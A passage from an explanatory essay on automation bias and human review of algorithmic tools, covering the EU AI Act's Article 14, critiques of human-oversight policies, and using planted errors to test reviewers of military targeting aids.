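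Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty on automation bias. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or policing, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, reject it, stop the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for systems such as those for hiring or policing, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone relying on Article 14 should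 confirm the current date for their system.

A duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish what someone was thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the Act puts too much of the duty on the software's makers, since bias depends partly on the workplace where people use it. They question whether requiring awareness is enough, and Skitka's experiment supports their doubt, because teaching students about omission errors did not reduce those errors. A regulator could more easily enforce a duty to test reviewers with planted errors and show that they catch a certain share.

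### Is required review only a formality?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that the policies fail because people cannot do the job they are given. He also thinks the policies do harm, because officials can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it. An agency may buy a faulty tool that it would not trust to make decisions alone, because a person will review its output.

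The reviewer can also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot tactical director came close to this when an Army board wanted to issue a reprimand.

Reviewers can catch a tool's mistakes under some conditions. The staff of the Allegheny hotline investigated many dangerous cases that their tool had scored too low, and West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Shereshevsky also considers it untested that reviewers merely rubber-stamp machine outputs. But his experiment measured how often participants approved strikes, not how often they were right, so it cannot show that any army's reviews are real either.

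Green proposes that an agency should have to show with evidence, before adopting a tool, that the tool is suitable and that people can oversee it as the policy assumes. An army could use planted errors to help meet this demand. It might allow a unit to use a targeting tool only while the tool's record and the low end of the reviewers' catch rate together keep the accuracy of approved strikes above the required threshold. The unit that caught 45 of 60 planted errors would pass with the tool that is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, since about 96% of approved strikes would be correct. It would fail with the tool that is wrong in 200, since the figure would drop to about 91%. The commander would then have to get a better tool, send fewer cases to each reviewer or stop using the system.

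Some limits work even when reviewers are not paying attention. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a strike based on a decision-support system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can change status between approval and attack. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon. An army could apply the same distinction to Maven's recommendations and require a fresh check only for places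 whose use can change, which would give its reviewers fewer cases to examine closely.

Test results would also make it harder to blame only the last person who signed. If a unit's reviewers miss half of the planted errors and the commander keeps sending them 800 targets a shift, the commander knows they will probably miss real errors too. A court could then ask why the commander carried on, as well as why a tired officer approved the file.
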